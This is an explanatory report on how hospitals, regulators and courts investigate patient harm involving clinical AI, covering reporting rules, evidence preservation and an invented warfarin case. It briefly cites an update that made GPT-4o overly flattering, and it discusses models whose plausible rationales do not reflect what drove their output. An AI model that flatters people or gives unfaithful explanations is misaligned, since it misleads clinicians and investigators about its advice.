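# Investigating harmful clinical decisions made with AI systems

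## What an investigation has to establish

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to produce a score, finding, recommendation or text for use in a patient's care. Clinicians use it to read scans, rank patients by risk, choose treatments and write up consultations. When a patient is harmed after a decision made with this software, the hospital's safety team, a regulator, a professional body or a court has to find out what happened. Often more than one of them investigates.

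Much of this work is the same as after any medical accident. The unfamiliar part concerns the output, which is whatever the software showed or wrote in the case. Many systems attach an explanation to their output, such as a coloured overlay on a scan or a paragraph of reasons, and investigators naturally turn to it. The central problem in these investigations is whether that explanation can serve as evidence of why the system produced its output, because a model can give a sensible reason that played no part in its answer.

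Nobody knows how often clinical AI injures patients. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) collects the available evidence. Of 266 safety reports about devices with machine learning, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Such reports don't include the number of patients exposed, and they rarely separate the AI component from the hardware, the data feed or the user.

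### The kinds of clinical AI and how each can lead to harm

Harm can come about in four ways: the output is wrong, someone misuses a correct output, nobody sees the output in time, or the input is missing or out of date, so even a sound model gives a bad answer.

Image readers mark or classify findings on scans and photographs. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a thyroid examination in which the clinician sees a benign cyst and the AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting a wrong mark would put the patient through needless and possibly harmful care, while overriding a correct one would leave a cancer untreated. Even an accurate model doesn't help the patient if its marks sit in a queue that nobody opens or if it receives last year's scan.

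Risk scores estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, develop sepsis or return to hospital. They draw on test results and vital signs, so a missing value can lower a score without anyone noticing. Scores can also become less accurate over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased. Staff accept fewer alerts the more often the alerts repeat, so they may ignore a correct one. Even a score that is right about every patient can cause harm if its threshold sends more people to a clinic than the clinic can see, because urgent cases then have to wait.

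An investigator who finds a harmful AI output still has to establish whether it caused an injury. Language-model assistants comment on a case in writing, using whatever text and data the hospital gives them. Some of the most direct field evidence on them comes from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers there found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and that 67 of those recommendations reached the final documentation. The reviewers also judged that an existing risk had been fully removed in 118 encounters. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators linked no serious adverse event to the assistant.

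AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. They had AI models search the notes for errors, then had other runs try to refute each suspected error. At least one error withstood this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in the notes of telephone calls, and two recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back. These were test consultations with no patient record. The error rate also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of the notes, it ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard.

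Anecdotal reports from live care point the same way. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a patient, also a healthcare professional, who spotted a misdiagnosis in an AI-written summary that the treating staff had missed. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes another case, in which a scan report of "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the nerve sheaths, was recorded as demyelination. A scribe's error may hurt nobody on the day, but it stays in the record, and the next clinician or AI system uses it as input.

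Device guidance shows an operator where an instrument is or where it should go. The best-known dispute concerns TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In about three years before its maker added machine learning, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured, according to a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. The reports are unconfirmed and do not include the number of operations, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. The present owner denies any causal link. The same investigation covers 16 reports that Medtronic's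 heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed them, accepted that one was a miss and attributed some of the others to how the data was displayed. If that is right, the software worked in those cases but the result did not reach the user properly.

### The five questions

Whatever the software, an investigation has to answer five questions: what the system produced, why it produced that, how people used it, whether it caused the harm, and who must now act or pay. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* warns against jumping from the first question to the last, because a harmful output does not by itself identify the person responsible.

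An investigation has to establish what the system produced, which often can't simply be looked up. An alert may have disappeared from the screen, or a clinician may have edited the draft before signing it. The model may also have changed since. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three AI scribes they tested, so they could report when they had collected the notes but not which software version had written them.

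Why the system produced its output depends on the input as well as the model. *After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026) argues that investigators need not examine every internal computation. Investigators do not have full access to a clinician's thinking either, and reconstruct decisions from the evidence that remains. This seems right, but the paper still asks for enough evidence to explain how and why the harm happened, and the model's own explanation may or may not be such evidence.

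An investigation has to establish how people used the AI system's output, including whether anyone saw it, checked it, had time to check it and had the authority to reject it. A rule requiring review doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the output. Fortune (2025) reported on a misdiagnosed patient in the UK whose medical practice apparently let an AI tool's factual errors into the record, although a clinician is required to review the output of such tools first.

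Whether the output caused the harm depends on what happened between the two. Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide the path to harm into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the behaviour of the AI, the response of the people who receive the output, the resulting change in care, and the injury. A fault at one stage does not always lead to the next. Care can also go wrong when the AI behaved soundly, as in the overloaded clinic.

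The question of who must act or pay has several answers because it covers several duties. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates legal liability, the treating clinician's responsibility, the hospital's duty to govern what it buys, and the developer's duties over accuracy and updates. It finds all four underspecified. In one study it reviews, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 missed cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found 13 that leave responsibility with the clinician and two that note the clinician remains responsible even though influence over the decision has spread to developers, vendors and the people who design the workflow.

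### Four kinds of inquiry

The same event can set off four inquiries, which ask for different things and need different degrees of certainty.

| Inquiry | Purpose | How sure it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | To find what contributed to the harm and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame | No legal standard; investigators weigh the evidence and state their confidence |
| Device regulation | To decide whether a product needs correction, restriction or withdrawal | Low for reporting: in the EU, a reasonable possibility that the device caused the incident |
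| Professional discipline | To decide whether a clinician is fit to practise | In the UK, disputed facts must be more likely than not; some US states demand clear and convincing evidence |
| Civil claim | To decide whether someone owes the patient compensation | More likely than not |

Suppose an expert puts the chance that the software caused an injury at 30%. A developer in the EU would very probably have to report the incident, but a patient with no stronger evidence would ordinarily lose the claim. The two results are consistent because reporting requires less proof than winning a claim. A hospital would be wrong to treat the report as an admission or the lost claim as clearing the product.

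A learning inquiry is usually a systems investigation, which looks for contributory factors in people, technology, tasks and organisation. Device regulation assigns much of the work to the developer. After a serious incident, EU law requires the manufacturer to investigate, evaluate the risk and issue a final report, as *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* sets out. The hospital preserves evidence and supports the inquiry. Incident reports alone seldom establish the cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found 275 reports in the FDA's database on one blood glucose monitor, 231 of them labelled "malfunction", although many resulted from user error. In one case, the user had loaded expired test strips.

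The product may also fall outside medical device regulation. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 27 AI scribes in use in the English health service, none of them regulated as medical devices. The UK regulator has since accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), but the law has not changed yet.

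Disciplinary proceedings and civil claims both focus on the clinician. A malpractice claim depends on whether the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and so harmed the patient. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* points out that AI advice complicates this test, since a surgeon might be negligent for following a flawed recommendation or for ignoring a good one. Medical defence organisations in the UK hold that a malfunctioning tool is no defence, as Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*.

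### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually drove the output. Suppose a sepsis score sets off an alert, and the accompanying list of reasons puts the patient's blood lactate first. The list is faithful if the score drops below the alert level when someone enters a normal lactate, but stays above it when they change the other items instead.

An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. Suppose an assistant recommends a low dose of an antibiotic and gives poor kidney function as the reason. A pharmacist would find that plausible. But the assistant recommends the same dose when the kidney results are normal, because it takes the figure from a template elsewhere in the notes, so the explanation is unfaithful.

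A reader can judge from an explanation itself whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the system reached its output, so a plausible explanation is easily mistaken for a faithful one. Explanations also do not reliably make clinicians more cautious. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection against the wrong advice. The study measured how the explanations affected clinicians, not whether the explanations were faithful.

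### A constructed case: the warfarin dose

The following case is invented, numbers included.

A 74-year-old woman takes 3 mg of warfarin a day. Warfarin slows clotting, and doctors adjust the dose using the INR, a measure of clotting time. Her target INR is 2 to 3, because a lower value raises her risk of a clot and a higher one raises her risk of bleeding. She enters hospital with pneumonia, and the team gives her clarithromycin, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The hospital's language-model assistant recommends raising her daily warfarin dose to 5 mg. Its written rationale is that her INR is 1.6.

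That result was nine days old. The morning's result was 2.7, well within the target, but the interface failed to send it to the assistant. The input also included an old note with a copied line, "plan: increase warfarin to 5 mg". The doctor accepted the advice after 40 seconds. On day four the woman's INR was 8.1 and she bled.

*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* lists the places where responsibility can go unnoticed in such cases: the model, the input data, the workflow, the interface and the degree of human oversight. All of them are candidates here. The stale INR is the obvious one, because the rationale cites it and an INR of 1.6 would be a reason to consider more warfarin. But it explains the choice of 5 mg less well, because doctors usually adjust warfarin in small steps and going from 3 mg to 5 mg is an increase of two thirds. The copied line also contains a 5 mg dose,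 though that dose is common for warfarin and the match could be chance.

The harm may have had causes other than the two INR readings. The advice didn't account for the clarithromycin, which would have made a higher dose hazardous even if her INR had still been 1.6. The doctor spent 40 seconds on the advice, and an investigator would want to know whether the 2.7 reading was visible on another screen during that time. The infection and the antibiotic might also have pushed her INR to a dangerous level on the old dose, in which case the advice was still wrong but she might have bled without the increase.

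Several of these may be true together, but they call for different remedies. If the stale result drove the advice, the hospital has to fix an interface and find out which other patients' results went missing. If the copied line did, another patient with an old plan in the notes could get the same kind of advice even when the interface works. The rationale on the screen points to the stale result. It is clinically sensible, and anyone can confirm that the 1.6 was in the input, but nobody can tell from reading the rationale whether the 1.6 produced the 5 mg.

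## Noticing that AI was involved and reporting it

Investigators examine a model's output after an injury only if someone suspects that a model was involved. In the warfarin case, ward staff would see a patient bleeding with an INR of 8.1 after a dose increase during a course of clarithromycin. Pharmacists know that combination well, and it is enough to explain the bleeding. A reviewer could reasonably file the event as a prescribing error and never learn that an AI assistant had recommended the dose.

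### Why AI involvement goes unseen

Patients and relatives are often the first to notice that care has gone wrong, but Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that they are at a disadvantage with clinical AI. They usually can't see the tool at work, so a complaint may describe the harm without mentioning the tool. In an April 2026 YouGov poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of any AI scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably involved no scribe, so the poll doesn't show how many patients went uninformed. But one patient told Healthwatch England that they had learned by chance, days later, that the surgery had been using AI.

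Staff may not know either, because a risk score in the electronic record can look like any other number on the screen. ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had met an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and the answers are impressions, but about a third of respondents were unsure even though their job is to know about such problems.

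The medical record often doesn't show that AI was involved, because once a clinician signs an AI scribe's draft, it reads like any other note by that clinician. Stanciuc describes a scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one, and another that wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Anyone who found these errors months later would probably blame the doctor.

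Doctors correct many errors before anyone reports them. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, found 141 who used an AI scribe. Of these, 45 said they saw errors often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant or critical implications. More than half of the users still rated the notes better than their standard ones. A doctor who corrects such errors while editing has little reason to file an incident report for each one, so near misses that could warn other clinics go unrecorded.

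### From the ward to the national database

In England, a report starts in the hospital's own incident system, where NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to record safety concerns. These local systems feed a national database, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service. If the product is a medical device, the hospital should also report to the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), through its Yellow Card scheme. The scheme accepts reports of defective or inherently unsafe software as well as hardware, according to its advice in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners.

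A device's manufacturer has a heavier duty and must tell the MHRA about any event that directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, according to the MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025).

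A report can stop at any point on this route. Ward staff won't file one about the software if they don't suspect it. If the form has no question about AI, the safety team may receive only "wrong warfarin dose" and have no reason to ask where the dose came from. The national database then records a medication error that a later search for AI incidents won't find. The developer isn't told, and the interface that failed to send the morning's INR to the assistant may keep failing to send results for other patients.

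The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems across England's health service, has similar doubts. Its report *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* describes signs that the processes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is noticing new risks.

After a death, a coroner who sees a risk of more deaths can also issue a Prevention of Future Deaths report. *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (November 2026), a briefing by the law firm Weightmans, still described such reports on AI as likely to start appearing. Their absence is weak evidence of safety, because a coroner can only raise a concern about AI if someone has told the inquest that AI was used.

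### When the law requires a report

The manufacturer's duty to report depends on whether its software is legally a medical device. In Great Britain, the test is the purpose the manufacturer gives the software in the instructions, labelling and advertising. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) applies this test to AI scribes, which official documents call ambient voice technology. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests without a clinician's review, but not if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts a letter for review, or suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud.

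The MHRA gives examples of two AI scribes that only summarise consultations. The first is not a medical device. The second is, because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't cancel a medical claim made elsewhere. An administrative scribe doesn't become a device if it invents a diagnosis in a summary, although the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against such output. If either scribe recorded the wrong drug name and a patient was injured as a result, only the second scribe's manufacturer would therefore have a duty to report it.

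The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar tools may face different rules because of how companies market them rather than how they work in practice. The test has some logic, since software that reproduces a medical textbook may influence a diagnosis without being a diagnostic device. The MHRA (2026) also argues that a clear line will speed up the adoption of lower-risk tools, and it leaves clinicians responsible for checking the output. For incident reporting, however, the RCP's argument is stronger, because a manufacturer is best placed to see errors across its customers but doesn't have to report them under the rules when its scribe is not a device.

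US law exempts some decision support altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

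The FDA's mandatory device reports don't cover exempt software. Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation tools also fall outside the agency's authority. Some fall outside federal regulation entirely.

In the warfarin case, the developer could argue that the assistant met the fourth condition because it showed its rationale, so the doctor could review the basis for the advice. But if the copied line about 5 mg drove the recommendation, the rationale didn't show that basis. The argument depends on the rationale being faithful, which an investigation has to determine.

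EU device law has no equivalent exemption. Software that its manufacturer intends for treatment decisions is a device even when a clinician can check its reasoning. The manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if the incident involves a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days if it poses a serious threat to public health.

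Article 73 of the EU's AI Act adds a reporting duty for developers of high-risk AI systems, once the Act's high-risk rules apply. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Act's 2024 text, however, developers of AI systems that are already medical devices report only the breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, while injuries stay under device law. The bleeding in the warfarin case would therefore be reported to the device authorities. A device that worked worse for one ethnic group might come under Article 73 if it breached anti-discrimination law.

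### What the existing reports show

The 266 US reports on machine-learning devices came from the FDA's public database and covered January 2015 to October 2021. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm. The FDA did not record which devices used machine learning, so the researchers had to compile a list of 508 candidates from earlier studies and check approval documents and marketing material for each device that appeared in a report. The reports concerned only 25 devices, and 184 were about a single mammography device. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, and hospitals and other facilities filed 11.

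Few of these reports were about bad advice from a model. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the reports, and the researchers attributed only 25 to errors in the algorithm. Of the 43 reports that described harm, 23 involved extra X-ray exposure, mostly because staff had to repeat a failed scan.

Mistakes in using a device were reported less often than faults in the device but were more often harmful. Ten of the 18 reports of use problems described harm (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems (13%). In one fatal case, the user of an ultrasound machine had replaced the manufacturer's image settings with their own, and the scan failed to show a leaking heart valve. The difference in harm rates may partly reflect what gets reported, because manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, while users may not report their harmless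 mistakes.

Like the TruDi reports, these reports don't include the total number of uses, so readers can't calculate a rate of harm from them. Each may also record only a suspected cause. In its own review, Medtronic accepted only one of the 16 misses reported for its heart monitors. The true number could be anywhere from one to 16, and settling it would take an independent reviewer with access to the recordings.

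Recalls can be expressed as a rate, but per product rather than per patient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 43 (4.8%) of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices had been recalled. A company may recall a product for a fault that injured no one, while a product that regularly misleads its users may stay on the market because nobody has connected the injuries. Software updates make those injuries harder to connect. They cite another study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received a new software version, and note that the records don't fully link versions to adverse events. A cluster of reports may therefore combine faults from different versions.

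AI scribes often fall outside device reporting, so researchers have turned to less formal sources. For *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) searched four clinician forums on Reddit, covering 2023 to 2025. After filtering for relevance, they divided 952 posts and comments from 162 threads into 2,267 "incident segments", short passages that each describe one experience.

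A segment could describe a failure, a workaround or a way of checking notes, so the number of segments is not a count of errors. Most of the search terms paired a product's name with a word such as "error" or "hallucination", so the search favoured bad experiences. The researchers did not verify that contributors were clinicians, and they say their design cannot confirm harm to patients.

The forums are more useful for learning how errors get through. Contributors described scribes that invented content, left things out or attributed words to the wrong speaker. They also described crashes and tedious copying between systems. They linked these problems to rigid templates, poor connections with the patient record, billing pressure and too little time for checking. Atiku and colleagues conclude that these conditions help determine whether someone corrects an error or carries it forward, but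 an incident report containing only "wrong drug in note" would omit them.

### New ways to report AI incidents

Duke Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works in Duke's AI governance programme, report that four more people join the usual safety review when an incident is flagged. They are a clinician with AI expertise, a member of the governance team, the person accountable for the tool's clinical use and the person accountable for the model. The reviewer records the severity, the root cause and the potential for harm, including when somebody prevented the harm. Duke also keeps a separate log for concerns such as poor usability, and its dashboards adjust incident counts so that staff can compare tools and sites.

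The flag only works if the person filling in the form suspects that AI was involved. A nurse who reported the warfarin bleed might not know that the doctor had consulted an assistant. Another of the paper's proposals, that every hospital keep a searchable inventory of its AI tools, would help more here. The inventory would list each tool's purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it, so a reviewer could check whether any tool advises on drug doses even if the nurse hadn't ticked the flag. The paper also suggests a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for odd outputs, which could capture some of the errors that clinicians now correct without telling anyone.

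Hospitals may hesitate to share what they find if it could be used against them in court. Joyce and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider safe harbours, legal protections for those who report and share information. These might lead to more reports, but lawmakers would have to ensure that injured patients could still learn what had happened.

In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports of device problems since 1972, to errors and near misses involving AI. Healthcare staff across institutions can report free of charge and in confidence, and ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate and tell the reporter what they found. If they identify a risk, ECRI sends hazard reports to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. The network accepts reports on AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so staff can report an AI scribe's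 error whether or not the scribe is legally a medical device. But reporting is voluntary, and a rise in reports would not necessarily show that AI has become more dangerous, because staff could simply have become more aware of it.

According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI has since said that it will work with the FDA on tracking AI devices after hospitals start using them, and it is looking for US hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also advised hospitals that buy these devices to decide how staff will spot a failure and who has the authority to switch a device off.

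In England, HSSIB opened an investigation of AI scribes in the summer of 2026. It covers acute hospital care for adults and asks how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, what risks they pose, and how people understand accountability for the scribes' safety, locally and nationally. On 10 September, HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that the investigation had recently launched. She gave no findings. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027. Until then it is inviting patients, families and staff to describe their experiences, but only those who knew, or later found out, that a scribe was in use can do so.

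## Securing the records

Once someone suspects that an AI system played a part in an injury, the hospital has to secure the evidence quickly. The patient's medical record won't be enough. Electronic health records keep audit logs of who opened or changed an entry and when, but these logs don't capture the use of AI models, as Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI*. Outside companies hold much of the missing evidence, and some delete it within weeks.

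### What to collect and who holds it

A request to a language-model assistant can pass through four organisations' systems. The hospital has the patient's data. The record vendor supplies the electronic health record and often the window where the advice appears. The application developer builds the assistant, which selects notes and adds instructions. The model provider runs the underlying language model. One company may fill several of these roles. Contracts and settings determine how long each keeps its data, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

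| Evidence | What it settles | Who usually holds it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Which facts the model received, and how old they were | Application developer; hospital, if it logs requests | Days to months |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Whether those instructions steered the answer | Application developer | Until the next revision, unless the developer archives old ones |
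| Retrieved documents | Which notes or guidelines the software added to the input | Hospital has the originals; application developer has the list of those selected | Originals last for years; the list may not |
| Model and software version | Which system to test | Model provider and application developer | The version number can last for years; access to the model ends when the provider retires it |
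| Sampling settings, which control randomness | How far the answer could vary by chance | Application developer | Sometimes nobody logs them |
| Raw output | What the model wrote before software or staff changed it | Application developer and model provider | Days to months |
| Screen display | What the clinician could see, including warnings | Hospital and record vendor | Often only until the window closes |
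| Time stamps | The order of events, and how long the advice was open | All four | As long as the log that contains them |
| Edits or override | What the clinician changed, accepted or rejected | Hospital and record vendor | The signed version lasts; the draft may not |
| Local configuration | Whether the hospital's thresholds, templates or data links affected the output | Hospital and record vendor | Until the next change |
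| Approval and monitoring files | What the hospital knew about the tool's risks | Hospital | Usually years |

Investigators need to know the age of each input as well as its value. In the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON warns staff of circulatory failure. Noori and colleagues examined its predictions for patients who developed circulatory failure within the next eight hours. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest blood lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Clinicians could have taken a falling score as a sign of improvement when the data was only out of date. The researchers found the problem because their log recorded the time since each test as well as the result. An earlier evaluation had reported only a minor effect, but it left out the time points with missing lactate or blood-pressure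 measurements. A favorable evaluation in an approval file therefore doesn't rule out this kind of fault.

Investigators also need the original output, because a language model may answer the same question differently the next time. At a San Diego hospital system, a model answered questions about patients' notes for a report on sepsis care. Its repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. But when it was asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, its answers differed at least once for 36.6% of patients.

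Failed requests for data leave no trace in the output. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of a customer-service agent that offers generic advice when a limit on requests stops it from looking up a customer's order. They recommend that developers keep the errors from each connected tool, full inputs and outputs, and a log of changes for every new version. An incident report can contain a redacted copy while the developer keeps the complete one for investigators.

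Staff may also use a chatbot the hospital never approved, and the approved systems will have no record of it. In a study of nurses in Romania, *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, auditors checked web-traffic logs and logs of copying and uploading from patient records. These logs could link a nurse's account to an unapproved tool but not to a particular patient interaction, and they would miss a question typed into a personal phone.

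### How evidence disappears

An update can change a model's behaviour while its name and interface stay the same. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. If OpenAI had trouble explaining the effect of its own changes, a hospital has little chance of doing so without a version number and a log of changes.

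Hosted models run on the provider's computers, so the hospital can't keep a copy. After the provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can run the version recorded in the hospital's log. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the same version in the same software environment, on the developer's premises if necessary.

Providers also delete requests and answers. As of 2025, Anthropic stored them for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which the provider stored nothing by default. A hospital has good privacy reasons to want such a contract, but it then has to make sure that it or the application developer keeps a copy of the requests and answers.

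The audio is often the first record lost when a doctor uses an AI scribe. In ordinary use, the developer may delete the recording soon after the scribe drafts the note. If the note describes an examination that never took place, an investigator can then check it only against the memories of the doctor and the patient. Fox and colleagues could check the notes from their three scribes because they still had the recordings or scripts.

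Many systems keep the signed note but not the AI scribe's draft. Without the draft, an investigator can't tell whether the scribe wrote the wrong drug name or the doctor introduced it while editing.

Some interfaces store only the latest value of a test. When IT staff repair a broken link, new results overwrite the old value that the model used. The repair is good for patients, but anyone who checks the record afterwards will see correct, current data and won't be able to tell from it why the advice was wrong.

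### The first 48 hours

*Successful Patient Incident Investigations of Intelligent and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2026 conference session by the health-technology association HIMSS, stressed the need to preserve the "as-was" state of every system involved. Vendors, clinical engineers, IT staff and users change linked systems at different times, often without knowing that an investigation has begun. The steps below start with urgent safety measures and then secure the evidence most likely to be lost.

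1. Treat the patient and protect others. If the fault may be continuing, suspend the tool or warn its users, even at the cost of some evidence.
2. Photograph or record what is still on the screen before anyone closes the session, refreshes the record or signs a draft. Note the time on each system, because their clocks may differ.
3. Write to the record vendor, application developer and model provider within hours, asking them to suspend deletion. Give the user account and approximate times so that they can find the requests.
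4. Pause automatic updates and planned repairs where this is safe. Where it isn't, copy the settings and any queue of unsent messages first.
5. Export the input, retrieved documents, raw output, error logs and original test results. Make a read-only copy and calculate its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
6. Record every version number and setting, and ask the model provider how long that version will remain available.
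7. Ask the staff involved to write down what they saw and did while they still remember it.
8. By the end of the second day, list what is missing, who had it and when they deleted it.

The hash protects only the copy, so it can't reveal a change that someone made before the export. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* describes a system that logs each step from the clinician's question to the cited answer, and discusses logs that are tamper-evident from the start. Such logs would let investigators check for earlier changes too.

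EU medical device law requires a manufacturer investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the device in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. A hospital can cite this rule when it asks the manufacturer to hold back an update, although the manufacturer must still correct dangerous faults quickly.

### The entries that matter in the warfarin case

In the invented warfarin case, an investigator would look for these entries:

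- The laboratory system should contain the morning's INR of 2.7, with the times at which staff took the sample and released the result.
- The interface log should contain an error for that result, or no delivery at all.
- The assistant's input should contain the INR of 1.6 with a sample date nine days earlier.
- The list of retrieved notes should include the old note with the line "plan: increase warfarin to 5 mg", and the record's edit history may reveal when someone first wrote the line and who copied it.
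- The medication list in the input would settle whether the assistant had received the information about clarithromycin.
- The raw output and screen events should contain the 5 mg recommendation, its rationale and the doctor's acceptance 40 seconds after the advice appeared.

The 1.6 was a real result, so it would look normal until someone compared the assistant's input with the laboratory's records. The log also has to contain the number itself. If it contained only a link to "latest INR", an investigator opening the link after the repair might find the 8.1 from day four and wrongly conclude that the assistant had misread its data.

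With these entries, an investigator could establish that both the stale INR and the copied line had reached the model. To find out which one led to the 5 mg dose, they would have to rerun the model with one of them changed, which requires the exact original input and the same model version.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging, but this requirement doesn't yet apply to medical devices. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the developer and the organisation using the system. The article lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems. A developer of a clinical assistant could therefore argue that the system complies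 without logging the full input.

Article 19, also reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, gives hospitals a similar duty for logs under their own control. A hospital can't keep a log it never receives, so its contract with the developer needs to give it a copy or a way to get one.

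The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed all three duties. They now start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product-safety law, which include medical devices, according to the law firm Cobalt. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage.

Even after August 2028, many products may fall outside the rules. A developer that has sold at least one unit of a given type and model by then can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Cobalt notes that the Omnibus doesn't define what counts as such a change. This will probably cause disputes over software that is updated often.

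The European Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases, it may limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19 but not those in Article 26. A hospital could therefore still have to keep logs even where the Commission had relaxed the developer's duty to produce them.

HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, has a Security Rule that requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rule doesn't specifically require them to log a model's input or output. A hospital's audit trail can therefore show who opened the warfarin patient's record but contain nothing about the model's advice.

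UK data-protection law similarly requires hospitals to keep patient data secure and to be able to show that they do. Access logs are a common way to show this. England's health service has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their software. Both require a safety case and a log of known hazards. These files could show whether anyone had foreseen a missing laboratory result, but they don't record what happened to a particular patient. They may also be incomplete. Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026) reports that an HSSIB investigation into electronic prescribing found inadequate national oversight of compliance with digital safety standards.

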